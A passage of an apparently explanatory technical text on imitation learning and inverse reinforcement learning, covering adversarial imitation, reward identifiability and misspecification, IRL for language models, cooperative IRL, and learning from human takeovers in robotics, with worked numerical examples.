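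Matching the demonstrations exactly would be a mistake with limited data. A few demonstrations leave out almost all the state-action pairs that the expert might visit, and an exact match would require the learner to avoid every one of them. Ho and Ermon therefore train a classifier, a network that takes a state and an action and estimates the probability D that the pair came from the learner. Because a network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, the learner does not have to reproduce the recorded pairs exactly.

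Training alternates between two steps. The learner makes some attempts, and the classifier trains to tell them from the demonstrations. Then the learner trains by reinforcement learning with −ln D as its reward, which is high when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. As a formula, the policy minimises and the classifier maximises

E_learner[ln D(s, a)] + E_expert[ln(1 − D(s, a))]

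For the commuter, the best possible classifier can be worked out by hand. D for a route is the learner's frequency divided by the sum of the learner's and the expert's frequencies. With the expert at 80% for route A, the rewards are as follows:

| Learner takes A | D for A | D for B | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 80% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
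| 95% of the time | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 1.61 |

At 50%, the learner gets more reward from A, so it takes A more often. At 95%, it gets more reward from B and moves back to B. At 80%, both routes give the same reward, and the classifier does no better than chance.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm already had this structure. It chooses weights that separate the expert from every policy found so far, then trains the next policy to land on the expert's side. Ho and Ermon's version replaces the weighted features with a neural network and updates the policy a little at a time instead of solving a full reinforcement learning problem in each round.

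Experiments compared the adversarial method with behavioural cloning and two feature-based methods on nine simulated control tasks, using trained networks as experts. The adversarial method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, it equalled the expert with every amount of data tested, while cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. But cloning needed fewer demonstrations on Reacher, a simple arm that moves to a target.

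The adversarial learner needed many attempts to get these results, about as many as the expert network had needed to learn the task from its true reward. That is tolerable in a simulator, but a real humanoid robot would fall over many times. Ho and Ermon suggest reducing the number of attempts by starting from a cloned policy, which takes no practice to learn.

### Why practice reduces compounding error

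The three methods need different things in addition to demonstrations:

| Method | Must be specified in advance | Access to the environment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | Features | Model or simulator, with a reinforcement learning program | Policies with the expert's feature counts |
| Maximum entropy | Features | Model of how actions change the state | Reward weights and a probability for each trajectory |
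| Adversarial imitation | Network designs | Many practice attempts | Policy |

All three compare the expert's behaviour with the learner's actual or modelled behaviour over a whole attempt, whereas the training loss in cloning covers only the expert's states. Suppose a car drifts out of its lane after one second and stays out for the rest of a minute. At ten steps a second, feature matching counts 590 steps outside the lane, compared with none for the expert. Adversarial imitation would also give those steps a low reward. Training therefore favours steering back, even though no demonstration shows how.

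Practice also removes the obstacle behind one of the exponential results for cloning. Simchowitz and colleagues' two machines produced identical demonstrations but needed different corrections. Practising on either machine reveals the learner's growing sideways error. Since the expert's error is always zero, a classifier can easily tell the learner from the expert, and the reward is higher for whichever correction keeps the error small. DAgger gets the right correction by querying the expert, whereas adversarial imitation has to find it by trial and error.

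Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, compared the two approaches mathematically. They discount future rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts only γᵗ as much as one received now. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. If training leaves an error ε, the loss in return is at most

- 2√2 · r · √ε / (1 − γ)² for cloning, where r is the largest possible reward per step
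- on the order of √ε / (1 − γ) for adversarial imitation.

Increasing the effective horizon from 100 to 1,000 steps therefore multiplies the first limit by 100 and the second by 10. Xu and colleagues also give an example in which the quadratic growth for cloning occurs.

However, ε measures different things in the two formulas. For cloning, it is the difference between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities in the expert's states. For adversarial imitation, it is the difference between all the state-action pairs the expert visits and all those the learner visits, so it already includes any drift. The second error is harder to reduce, and Xu and colleagues state that their result does not mean that adversarial imitation is better overall.

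Data requirements also complicate the comparison between cloning and adversarial methods. If the expert is deterministic and the policy class contains it, the upper bound on cloning's error is inversely proportional to the number of recorded pairs. The sampling error in the adversarial method shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data, so 100 times as much data reduces it by a factor of 10. The classifier can also miss real differences between the learner and the expert if it is too simple, or fit chance patterns in the data if it is too flexible.

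Foster and colleagues' guarantee that longer attempts need not make cloning worse is consistent with this, because they count whole demonstrations, and longer demonstrations contain more recorded pairs. Xu and colleagues instead hold the error per step or the number of pairs fixed. The case for practice is strongest when cloning's assumptions fail, for instance because demonstrations are scarce, or because commands are continuous and small errors grow.

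### Which learned rewards can be reused

The taxi experiment tests transfer as well as prediction. Each destination creates a new planning problem, and Ziebart and colleagues used one set of weights for all of them. The weights therefore worked for destinations other than those they were learned from. But the drivers, city and vehicles stayed the same, so the experiment does not show that the weights would suit a delivery van in another city.

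Adversarial imitation largely loses this advantage. Once the learner takes route A 80% of the time, the classifier in the example gives both routes a reward of 0.69. A new learner trained on that final reward would not learn to prefer A, although the maximum-entropy reward still differs by 1.39 between the routes. The classifier's output depends on the policy it last trained against, so it can guide improvements to that policy but is not a lasting description of the task.

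Optimising against a fixed classifier can also go wrong. Robohub's *End to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker and was rewarded according to a classifier's estimate of success. The robot found a peculiar arm position for which the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0, although the object was not on the marker. The classifier had not been trained on any such attempt. The researchers solved this by continuing to train it with the robot's new attempts as examples of failure, much as adversarial imitation does.

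Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a wrong reward is acceptable in imitation learning as long as it helps the learner imitate, but not when the goal is to find out what a person actually prefers. Reusing the reward in a new environment is closer to the second case, because two rewards that explain the same demonstrations can lead to different behaviour there.

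### Inverse reinforcement learning for language models

A language model needs no separate model of its environment, and it can practise safely, but generating text takes time. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version that avoids even this cost by training only on the written answers used for supervised fine-tuning. It adapts an earlier method called IQ-Learn, and adds one term to the usual log loss:

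loss = −ln π(a|s) + λ [v(s) + ln π(a|s) − γv(s′)]²

Here v(s) is an estimate of the value of the text so far, computed from the scores the model gives to all possible next fragments. The part in square brackets is, up to scale, the reward that the model's scores imply for fragment a. The added term keeps this reward small, so the model cannot give a fragment a high probability without accounting for the value of the resulting text. With λ = 0, the formula is ordinary fine-tuning.

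Suppose γ = 1, the value is 3.0 before a fragment and 2.5 after it, and the model gives the fragment a probability of 0.3. The log loss is 1.20, and the bracket is 3.0 − 1.2 − 2.5 = −0.7. With λ = 0.1, the extra term adds about 0.05. That term would be zero if the probability were 0.61, or if the two values differed by 1.20. The scores for later text therefore affect how the model learns earlier fragments, whereas log loss treats each fragment separately.

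Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this on models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, using school mathematics problems, summarisation and English-to-German translation. They report small gains in task performance over ordinary fine-tuning and a larger gain in the diversity of answers. The gains were greater with less training data and with longer answers, as one would expect if compounding error were part of the problem. On small sets of news summaries, ordinary fine-tuning got worse as training went on, while the new method did not. However, some comparisons depended on how randomly the model chose its words, and ordinary fine-tuning was competitive at the lower end of the accuracy range.

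The extra computation was modest. An update took 196 milliseconds instead of 189 for the smallest model, and 1,355 instead of 1,031 for the largest. Letting the smallest model generate its own answers during training added another 443 milliseconds per update. This practice improved diversity but hardly changed accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because a model that writes a wrong word usually cannot delete it, so it has little to learn about recovering from mistakes. The adversarial method was harder to use because it had to start from a fine-tuned model and was very difficult to keep stable with PaLM 2, the newer of the two model families tested.

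They also tested whether the inferred reward could be used to rank new answers by quality, using a version trained partly on the model's own text. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the reward ordered the answers exactly as a standard measure of quality did. The correlation was 0.64 for one set of summaries, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics, while for rewards extracted from ordinary fine-tuning it was close to zero. The measures for summaries and translation count overlap with a reference text, so a reward can correlate with them by scoring answers higher when they resemble the demonstrations. The reward was much less informative in mathematics, where only the final number counts.

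Current methods for distilling one language model into another are closely related to adversarial imitation. On-policy distillation needs no classifier, because the teacher's and student's probabilities are both available. In the earlier example, the student gives the two fragments probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.6. The student is therefore five times as likely as the teacher to write both (0.15 against 0.03). If half the texts came from each model, a perfect classifier would give this pair a 5/6 probability of being the student's. The log odds that the teacher wrote it are ln(1/5) ≈ −1.6, which is the sum of the two training signals, −2.3 and +0.7. We don't have these probabilities for human writers, so learning a reward from their answers still requires a classifier or a method like that of Wulfmeier and colleagues.

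## What behaviour cannot reveal about a reward

A learner that knows exactly what the expert would do in every state can still infer the wrong reward. One reason is partial identifiability, which means that several rewards would produce the same behaviour, so further demonstrations cannot separate them. If this is the only problem, the true reward is still among the candidates. The other reason is misspecification. The learner has to assume some link between reward and behaviour, such as "drivers always take the best route", and if that assumption is false, it may exclude the true reward.

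### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

If the learner assumes that experts always act optimally, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. A reward of 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for everything else also fits, though it only restates the expert's policy. The maximum-entropy model rules out the zero reward for the commuter who takes route A on 80% of days, because under that reward the commuter would take each route half the time.

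It does not rule out reward shaping, which adds two terms to the reward for each step from a state s to the next state s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, and Φ assigns a number to each state. The numbers are arbitrary, except that Φ must be 0 once the attempt has ended. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping never changes which policy is best. Suppose that γ = 0.9, and that Φ is 5 while the arm holds the mug and 0 otherwise:

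| Step | Φ before | Φ after | Added reward | Added reward after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, reach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, grip | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.05 |
| 3, carry | 5 | 5 | −0.5 | −0.405 |
| 4, let go | 5 | 0 | −5 | −3.645 |

The additions sum to zero. R′ looks like the reward of someone who likes picking up mugs and dislikes letting go of them, but it leads to the same behaviour as R. In general, the arm loses any shaping reward it gained by entering a state when it leaves that state, so shaping changes the return of every attempt from the same starting state by the same amount.

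Engineers also use shaping deliberately, to guide a learner towards a goal without changing the task. This works only if the added rewards and penalties cancel out. If a robot arm gets a bonus for gripping a mug but no penalty for letting go, it could earn more reward by picking the mug up and putting it down repeatedly. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of hand-designed bonuses to additions that do not have the form above.

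*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how much of the reward remains undetermined when the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model. With 10 states and 3 actions, a reward consists of 30 numbers. The expert's action probabilities provide only 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves 10 numbers, one per state, that can take any value.

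### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. A robot that works in the same environment as the expert will find the same best policy whether it optimises R or R′. The zero reward is harmful even in that environment, because it would let the robot do anything.

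A wrong reward that fits the observed behaviour is more dangerous in a new environment, where it can lead to different actions from the true reward. Suppose a mug breaks one time in ten on the way to the shelf. If the true reward is 1 for a shelved mug and −2 for a broken one, carrying is worth 0.7 on average, against 0 for leaving the mug on the table. A reward of 0.5 for a shelved mug and 2.5 for a broken one gives the same average, so it predicts the same behaviour. If the robot then gets a slippery gripper that breaks half the mugs, carrying is worth −0.5 under the true reward, and the robot should leave the mug on the table. Under the other reward, carrying is worth 1.5, so the robot keeps carrying mugs and breaks half of them.

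Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any value. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action. It also allows any reward, however odd. An engineer who ruled out a bonus for breakage in advance would avoid the mistake with the mugs.

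### Watching the same preferences in two settings

Cao and colleagues show that observing a second expert can remove almost all the remaining freedom, if both experts have the same reward but discount the future differently. In the mug example, the shaping terms cancel at γ = 0.9. An expert with γ = 0.5 would weight the last three steps by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the terms would total 2.25 − 0.125 − 0.625 = 1.5. This expert would therefore pick up the mug more often under R′ than under R, and observation can show which reward is right. Observing behaviour in two environments also works if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. Only a constant added to every reward remains unknown, and in their setting it does not affect behaviour.

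Two environments are too similar to reveal the true reward if shaping it one way in the first and another way in the second can produce the same altered reward, according to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In practice, when environments barely differ, small errors in the estimated policies can also cause large errors in the estimated reward.

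A single environment can be enough to infer the reward if the task has a deadline. An expert's behaviour changes as time runs out, which helps the learner separate immediate rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues prove that this behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant if the learner knows the reward for the final state and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states.

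These results assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, so they do not directly cover the example where it depended on whether the mug broke. They also assume that the model of the expert is correct.

### Three readings of an 80% choice

The commuter's choices gave a reward difference of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 between the routes, but only because the model fixed how reliably people choose. A more general version has a rationality parameter, β:

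P(A) / P(B) = exp(β(R_A − R_B))

A large positive β describes someone who almost always picks the better route, and β = 0 someone who picks at random. A negative β describes someone who usually picks the worse one, perhaps because a faulty app swaps the two travel times. The same 80% fits all of these assumptions:

| Assumed β | Inferred R_A − R_B | Description of the commuter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | Prefers A, with some inconsistency |
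| 2 | 0.69 | Prefers A less strongly, but chooses more consistently |
| −1 | −1.39 | Prefers B, but systematically chooses badly |

The first two rows lead to the same recommendation unless the robot has to weigh the route against something else. If route A has a toll that counts as a loss of 1 point, the toll is worth paying when the difference is 1.39 but not when it is 0.69. The last row leads to the opposite recommendation even without a toll.

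*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a poker example in which two exactly opposite rewards explain the same action. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but her opponent Bob is playing with great confidence. She can call or fold, and she calls. She may want the money and, judging by the odds, think her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and, judging by his confidence, think his hand is better.

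### Why simplicity does not settle it

Watching Alice in other games might seem to be the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is not enough, however many games the learner sees:

1. A person's policy π results from a reward R and a planner p, where the planner is whatever turns the reward into actions, including all the person's biases. In symbols, π = p(R).
2. Observation can reveal at most π, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation.
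3. Every reward is compatible with π. For any R, there is a planner that turns it into π, for instance one that ignores the reward and always outputs π.
4. A learner might therefore look for the simplest pair of planner and reward, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair.
5. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.
6. A pair that matches our own judgements about what people want and where they go wrong is more complicated.

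If all six hold, a learner that prefers simplicity will choose an absurd explanation over a sensible one.

The absurd pairs are easy to construct. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always outputs the person's policy, π. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever action the person actually takes and treats them as perfectly rational. Each can be written as a program for π plus a few extra lines. No compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π, because applying the planner to the reward computes π.

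The sixth premise is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann say. They support it by pointing to how much detail a realistic account of bias would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include such facts, and people also disagree about which choices are irrational. But nobody has proved that a short description is impossible.

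A weaker form of the argument holds without that premise. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back gives the same policy and adds only a few lines to the program. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a commuter who wants to arrive early and chooses well from one who wants to arrive late and chooses badly. This result depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct pair of planner and reward has a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language with no such built-in answer.

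Observing the person in more environments does not help here, because π already covers their behaviour in all of them. The robot also risks a large loss. If any reward might be the true one, for every policy the robot could follow there is a reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

### How accurate the assumptions must be

People often agree when they judge each other's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that do not come from observation alone, and propose giving machines such "normative assumptions" too. For the commuter, assuming that β is positive is enough to rule out the reversed reading. It is harder to say how accurate an assumption must be in a task with many states and actions.

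*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows what behaviour cannot reveal about a reward under each of the three standard models of behaviour, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of the environment.

| Assumed model | Inferred reward has the right best policies if | Inferred reward ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | The model is exactly right and the expert shows every optimal action | No guarantee |
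| Noisily rational, with parameter β | The expert takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | Only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | A condition holds that has no simple description | Only the weight on randomness is wrong |

The noisily rational model is therefore much safer than assuming perfect choices, but it can identify the best policy and still rank the others wrongly. Suppose a commuter takes the best of three routes on 60% of days, the second-best on 10%, and the worst on 30% because it is familiar. The model correctly infers that the first route is best, but it ranks the worst route second because the commuter takes it more often than the second-best. If the best route closes, the model recommends the worst one.

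None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how actions change the state. The 2023 theorems count any difference in the best policies as a failure, so they leave open whether a tiny error has only tiny consequences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one, and two rewards that far apart are nearly unrelated. The same holds if the model of how actions change the state is slightly wrong.

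Shaping shows how this can happen. Suppose that the person's discount factor is 0.9 but the learner assumes 0.89. The learner can add shaping terms that cancel at 0.89, with Φ = 500 while the arm holds the mug. The added rewards are then 445 for gripping, −55 for carrying and −500 for letting go. At the true discount factor, they sum to

0.9 × 445 − 0.81 × 55 − 0.729 × 500 = −8.55

A robot that plans with this reward and the correct discount factor would leave the mug on the table, because the one point for shelving it would not offset a loss of 8.55.

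Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter as much. With β = 1, a commuter whose reward is 0.01 higher for A takes A on 50.25% of days, and one whose reward is 0.01 higher for B takes A on 49.75%. A learner could easily confuse the two and reverse the preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this weakness, including the noisily rational and maximum causal entropy models. But their measure of error ignores the size of the rewards, and a mistake about a difference of 0.01 barely affects this commuter. The mistake would be serious if the commuter had a strong preference but chose almost at random. With β = 0.01, a reward difference of 1 produces the same 50.25%.

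All these theorems concern what a learner can guarantee when almost any reward is possible. A method that prefers small rewards would be unlikely to select shaping terms in the hundreds. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of the failures, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. The taxi model's short list of road features is one such restriction that worked in practice.

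Experimental results are mixed. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study in which Chan and colleagues used models of bias from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. In a 2019 study, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, in a separate step from the reward, and ran into significant practical difficulties. Better assumptions therefore seem worth having even if imperfect, but engineers cannot assume that a nearly correct model of people yields a nearly correct reward.

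### Adding other kinds of data

Comparisons can remove ambiguity that demonstrations leave. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare short pieces of behaviour, and their choices follow the noisy formula with a known β, unlimited comparisons reveal the reward of every possible step. Inconsistent answers help because the learner can work out how large a difference in reward is from how often someone prefers one option, such as a shelved mug over one on the table in 73% of answers. If they always gave the same answer, the learner would know only that the shelf is better than the table and the table is better than a broken mug. That order fits a breakage penalty of 2, which makes carrying worth 0.7, but also a penalty of 20, which makes carrying worth −1.1.

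Combining two sources of data helps when each rules out rewards that the other does not. But most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several environments instead.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to comparisons, because an answer is a kind of behaviour. If someone picks route A in 80% of comparisons, all three readings of β remain possible. Even the statement "I prefer A" is evidence only if the learner assumes that people usually know what they want and report it honestly. That assumption is often reasonable, but the learner cannot get it from the answers themselves.

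### Demonstrators who know they are teaching

Someone making coffee efficiently has no reason to open the cupboard where the spare coffee is kept, but they might open it on purpose if they want a robot to make the coffee tomorrow. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds on this difference by describing learning as a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person therefore benefits from teaching, and the robot from learning.

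In their example, the person makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and at first the robot considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose θ = 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples:

| Person makes | Value of the person's items | Robot then makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
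|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, so the robot concludes only that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. A teacher gives up 0.02 to show that the two items are worth almost the same, and gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice. The total value is 92(1 − θ) after making two staples and 51 after making one of each, so a teacher should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 ≈ 0.45 and 51/92 ≈ 0.55, whereas an expert who ignores the robot makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

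Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that learned to navigate a grid using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. An expert demonstrator went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A teaching demonstrator visited other good areas as well. Across 500 random rewards, the robot performed better after the teaching demonstrations. It learned best from them when it modelled the demonstrator as moderately reliable. A robot that models the demonstrator as random learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that models the demonstrator as perfect cannot distinguish between rewards with the same best path.

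Teaching reduces partial identifiability, because the person can choose demonstrations that distinguish between the remaining rewards. It does not remove misspecification, because the robot now needs a correct model of the teacher. If the person in the example makes two staples without thinking about the robot, but the robot assumes they are teaching, the robot will conclude that θ is below 0.45 and exclude the true value of 0.49. The theory also assumes that the person knows their own reward and pursues it competently, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour cannot establish this kind of assumption.

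The demonstrators in the grid experiment were programs, and people may find the role difficult. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) suggests that doing a task well could be easier than teaching it optimally, because a teacher also has to consider how the robot learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their optimal solutions assume the person and robot have agreed on a strategy in advance, but suggest that the solutions could still help train people to teach.

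## Human takeovers as training data

A person who takes over from a robot to save a mug is usually focused on the mug rather than on how best to teach the robot, so engineers have to decide how to use each part of the recording.

Suppose that a robot arm makes ten decisions a second and an attempt lasts ten seconds. One takeover divides the attempt into four segments:

| Segment | Steps | In control | What happens |
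|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1–40 | Robot | Gripper approaches the mug |
| Just before the takeover | 41–50 | Robot | Gripper slows and stops 2 cm short of the handle |
| Corrected | 51–70 | Person | Gripper moves 2 cm further, closes and lifts the mug |
| Resumed | 71–100 | Robot | Arm carries the mug to the shelf and lets go |

The intervention log records the handovers at steps 51 and 71, but not when the attempt started to go wrong. Engineers have to guess that point. Some methods count only the last step before the takeover as a mistake, while others count several. A network that cloned the whole recording would also copy the ten steps that made the takeover necessary.

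### Training only on the corrections

The simplest remedy is to leave the robot's own actions out of the training data. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets a driver take control of a car at any time and keep it until they hand it back. Only the segments the human drove are added to the original demonstrations. The policy is then retrained on the whole training set so far, as in DAgger.

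HG-DAgger also learns when to distrust the policy. The policy consists of several networks, which tend to disagree in situations that the training data cover poorly. For a policy that outputs steering and speed, the measure of disagreement, called doubt, is

d = √(v₁² + v₂²)

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the networks' steering and speed outputs. If these are 0.3 and 0.4, the doubt is 0.5. The computer records the doubt at every takeover and sets a threshold at the average of the last quarter of the values. After eight takeovers, of which the last two came at 0.5 and 0.7, the threshold would be 0.6. Earlier takeovers don't count because they involved much weaker policies than the final one.

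The test road had two lanes, with a car parked in one of them about every 30 metres. All policies started from 10,000 steps of human driving, then received about 2,000 more human labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioral cloning. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy was in control more often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the driver's labels got worse because the car seemed to respond late.

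The trained policy drove more safely when it started below the doubt threshold. It had about 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 departures when it started above the threshold in otherwise similar situations. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times in about a kilometre. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, while HG-DAgger's had no collisions and stayed on the road. Kelly and colleagues caution that this was too little driving for firm conclusions. They also consider the method unsuitable where a person cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

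### Letting the robot ask for help

Constant watching is tiring, and nobody can watch twenty arms at once. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) has the robot request a takeover when a state is either novel or risky. Novelty is the disagreement among several networks. Risk is 1 minus the robot's estimated chance of completing the task, with later successes counting slightly less. After 30 demonstrations, a gripper next to a mug handle is in a familiar state, but the risk can still be high because the handle is easy to miss.

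The user sets a budget for takeovers, for example 1% of steps. The computer then sets one threshold for novelty and one for risk, each placed so that only 1% of the states the robot has visited exceed it. Because either threshold can trigger a takeover, the total can be higher than the budget. In one experiment, novelty triggered a takeover at 1.15% of steps and risk at another 0.79%.

The robot gets control back when its proposed actions are close to the person's and its estimated risk is below the median. The low risk threshold keeps control from switching back and forth. The policy learns only from the person's steps, while the robot's steps help train the risk estimate.

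Hoque and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are earlier robot-gated methods that request help when they predict that the robot's action will differ from the person's. The success rates come from 100 attempts without help, and the other columns are averages over successful training attempts.

| Method | Success without help | Takeovers per attempt | Human steps per attempt |
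|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 24% | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 24% | 3.9 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 48% | 1.5 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | 57% | 1.5 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73% | 0.9 | 43.6 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49% | 0.8 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49% | 1.0 | 7.8 |

ThriftyDAgger had fewer human takeovers than HG-DAgger but used more than twice as many human steps, so part of its advantage may come from having more data. The extra data cannot explain the whole advantage, because the version without novelty also used many human steps and did worse than HG-DAgger. On a real surgical robot routing a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, too small a difference to show which is better.

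The clearest benefit appeared when ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a robot signaled for help. With HG-DAgger, they had no game because they had to watch all three robots, yet the robots completed only 5.1 tasks per session, compared with 9.2 with ThriftyDAgger. LazyDAgger also reached 5.1, and its users found 20.9 pairs of cards, compared with 33.0 for ThriftyDAgger's users.

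### Giving each segment a weight

Of the 80 steps that HG-DAgger discards in the mug example, 70 were fine. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, keep them. Their system, Sirius, assigns every step i to a class cᵢ, which is demonstration, robot, pre-intervention or intervention. It then trains by behavioural cloning with a weight w for each class:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ w(cᵢ) ln π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

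Interventions get a high weight because they show how to handle the situations that are hardest for the robot. Pre-interventions get a low weight because the person evidently thought the robot was about to fail. Suppose the data contain ten pre-intervention steps in which the robot closes its gripper too early, and five intervention steps in nearly the same state that move the gripper further. Without weights, the policy learns to close the gripper early two times out of three. If pre-interventions had a weight of 0.1 and interventions a weight of 3, the totals would be 1 and 15, and the policy would close it early one time in sixteen.

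Reinforcement learning could estimate how good each action was instead of relying on fixed weights. But a person who steps in whenever necessary produces a dataset in which every attempt eventually succeeds. Liu and colleagues found that existing methods for learning values from recorded data struggled when the data contained no failures.

Sirius's reported success rates on two simulated and two real tasks were 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on real robots than those of the best earlier methods. Keeping only 15% of the data worked as well as keeping all of it, or better, because routine steps no longer crowded out the rare corrections. A later system, *ARMADA* (2025), which detects failures automatically, reduced the share of human intervention by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of training, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. However, ARMADA started with more human intervention,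 which left more room for reduction.

Sirius gives clumsy and skilful corrections the same weight in training, so its policy can learn poor technique from an operator who intervenes at the right moment but handles the object badly.

### Treating the takeover as a penalty

Noticing that something is going wrong is often easier than fixing it. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision has judged the situation correctly, but a car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore train on the decision to take over. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The method uses reinforcement learning to find a policy with as few takeovers as possible.

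In the mug example, step 50 gets the penalty, although the mistake began earlier. Reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to the actions that led there. With a discount of γ = 0.9 and no later takeover, the action at step 45 has a value of −0.9⁵ ≈ −0.59, and the action at step 20 only about −0.04. The corrected steps also go into the dataset as experience of what happens after each action, but the policy doesn't have to copy them.

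Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated experts of different quality. An expert usually took over when a separate value function rated the policy's action as clearly worse than the expert's own. In the table, 100 is the score of a very good reference policy.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand turns a pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
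| Hand turns a pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Two-legged walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopper | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| One-legged hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF learned to walk well from experts that could barely walk, but their takeovers were unusually well timed. A value function chose when they took over, and it could be far better than their actions. RLIF did worse when Luo and colleagues used a less accurate value function, and with random timing the weak walking expert was almost useless.

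The theory contains the same trade-off. Let V* be the best possible return, V_exp the return of the expert's own actions, and V_ref the return of the policy that corresponds to the expert's judgement. Apart from an error term that both methods share, DAgger's loss is at most V* − V_exp, while RLIF's is at most the smaller of V* − V_exp and V* − V_ref. If an expert's driving scores 40 points below the best possible return but the policy that corresponds to their judgement scores only 5 below, DAgger's limit is 40 and RLIF's is 5. RLIF's guarantee assumes that experts take over when they judge the policy's actions to be bad.

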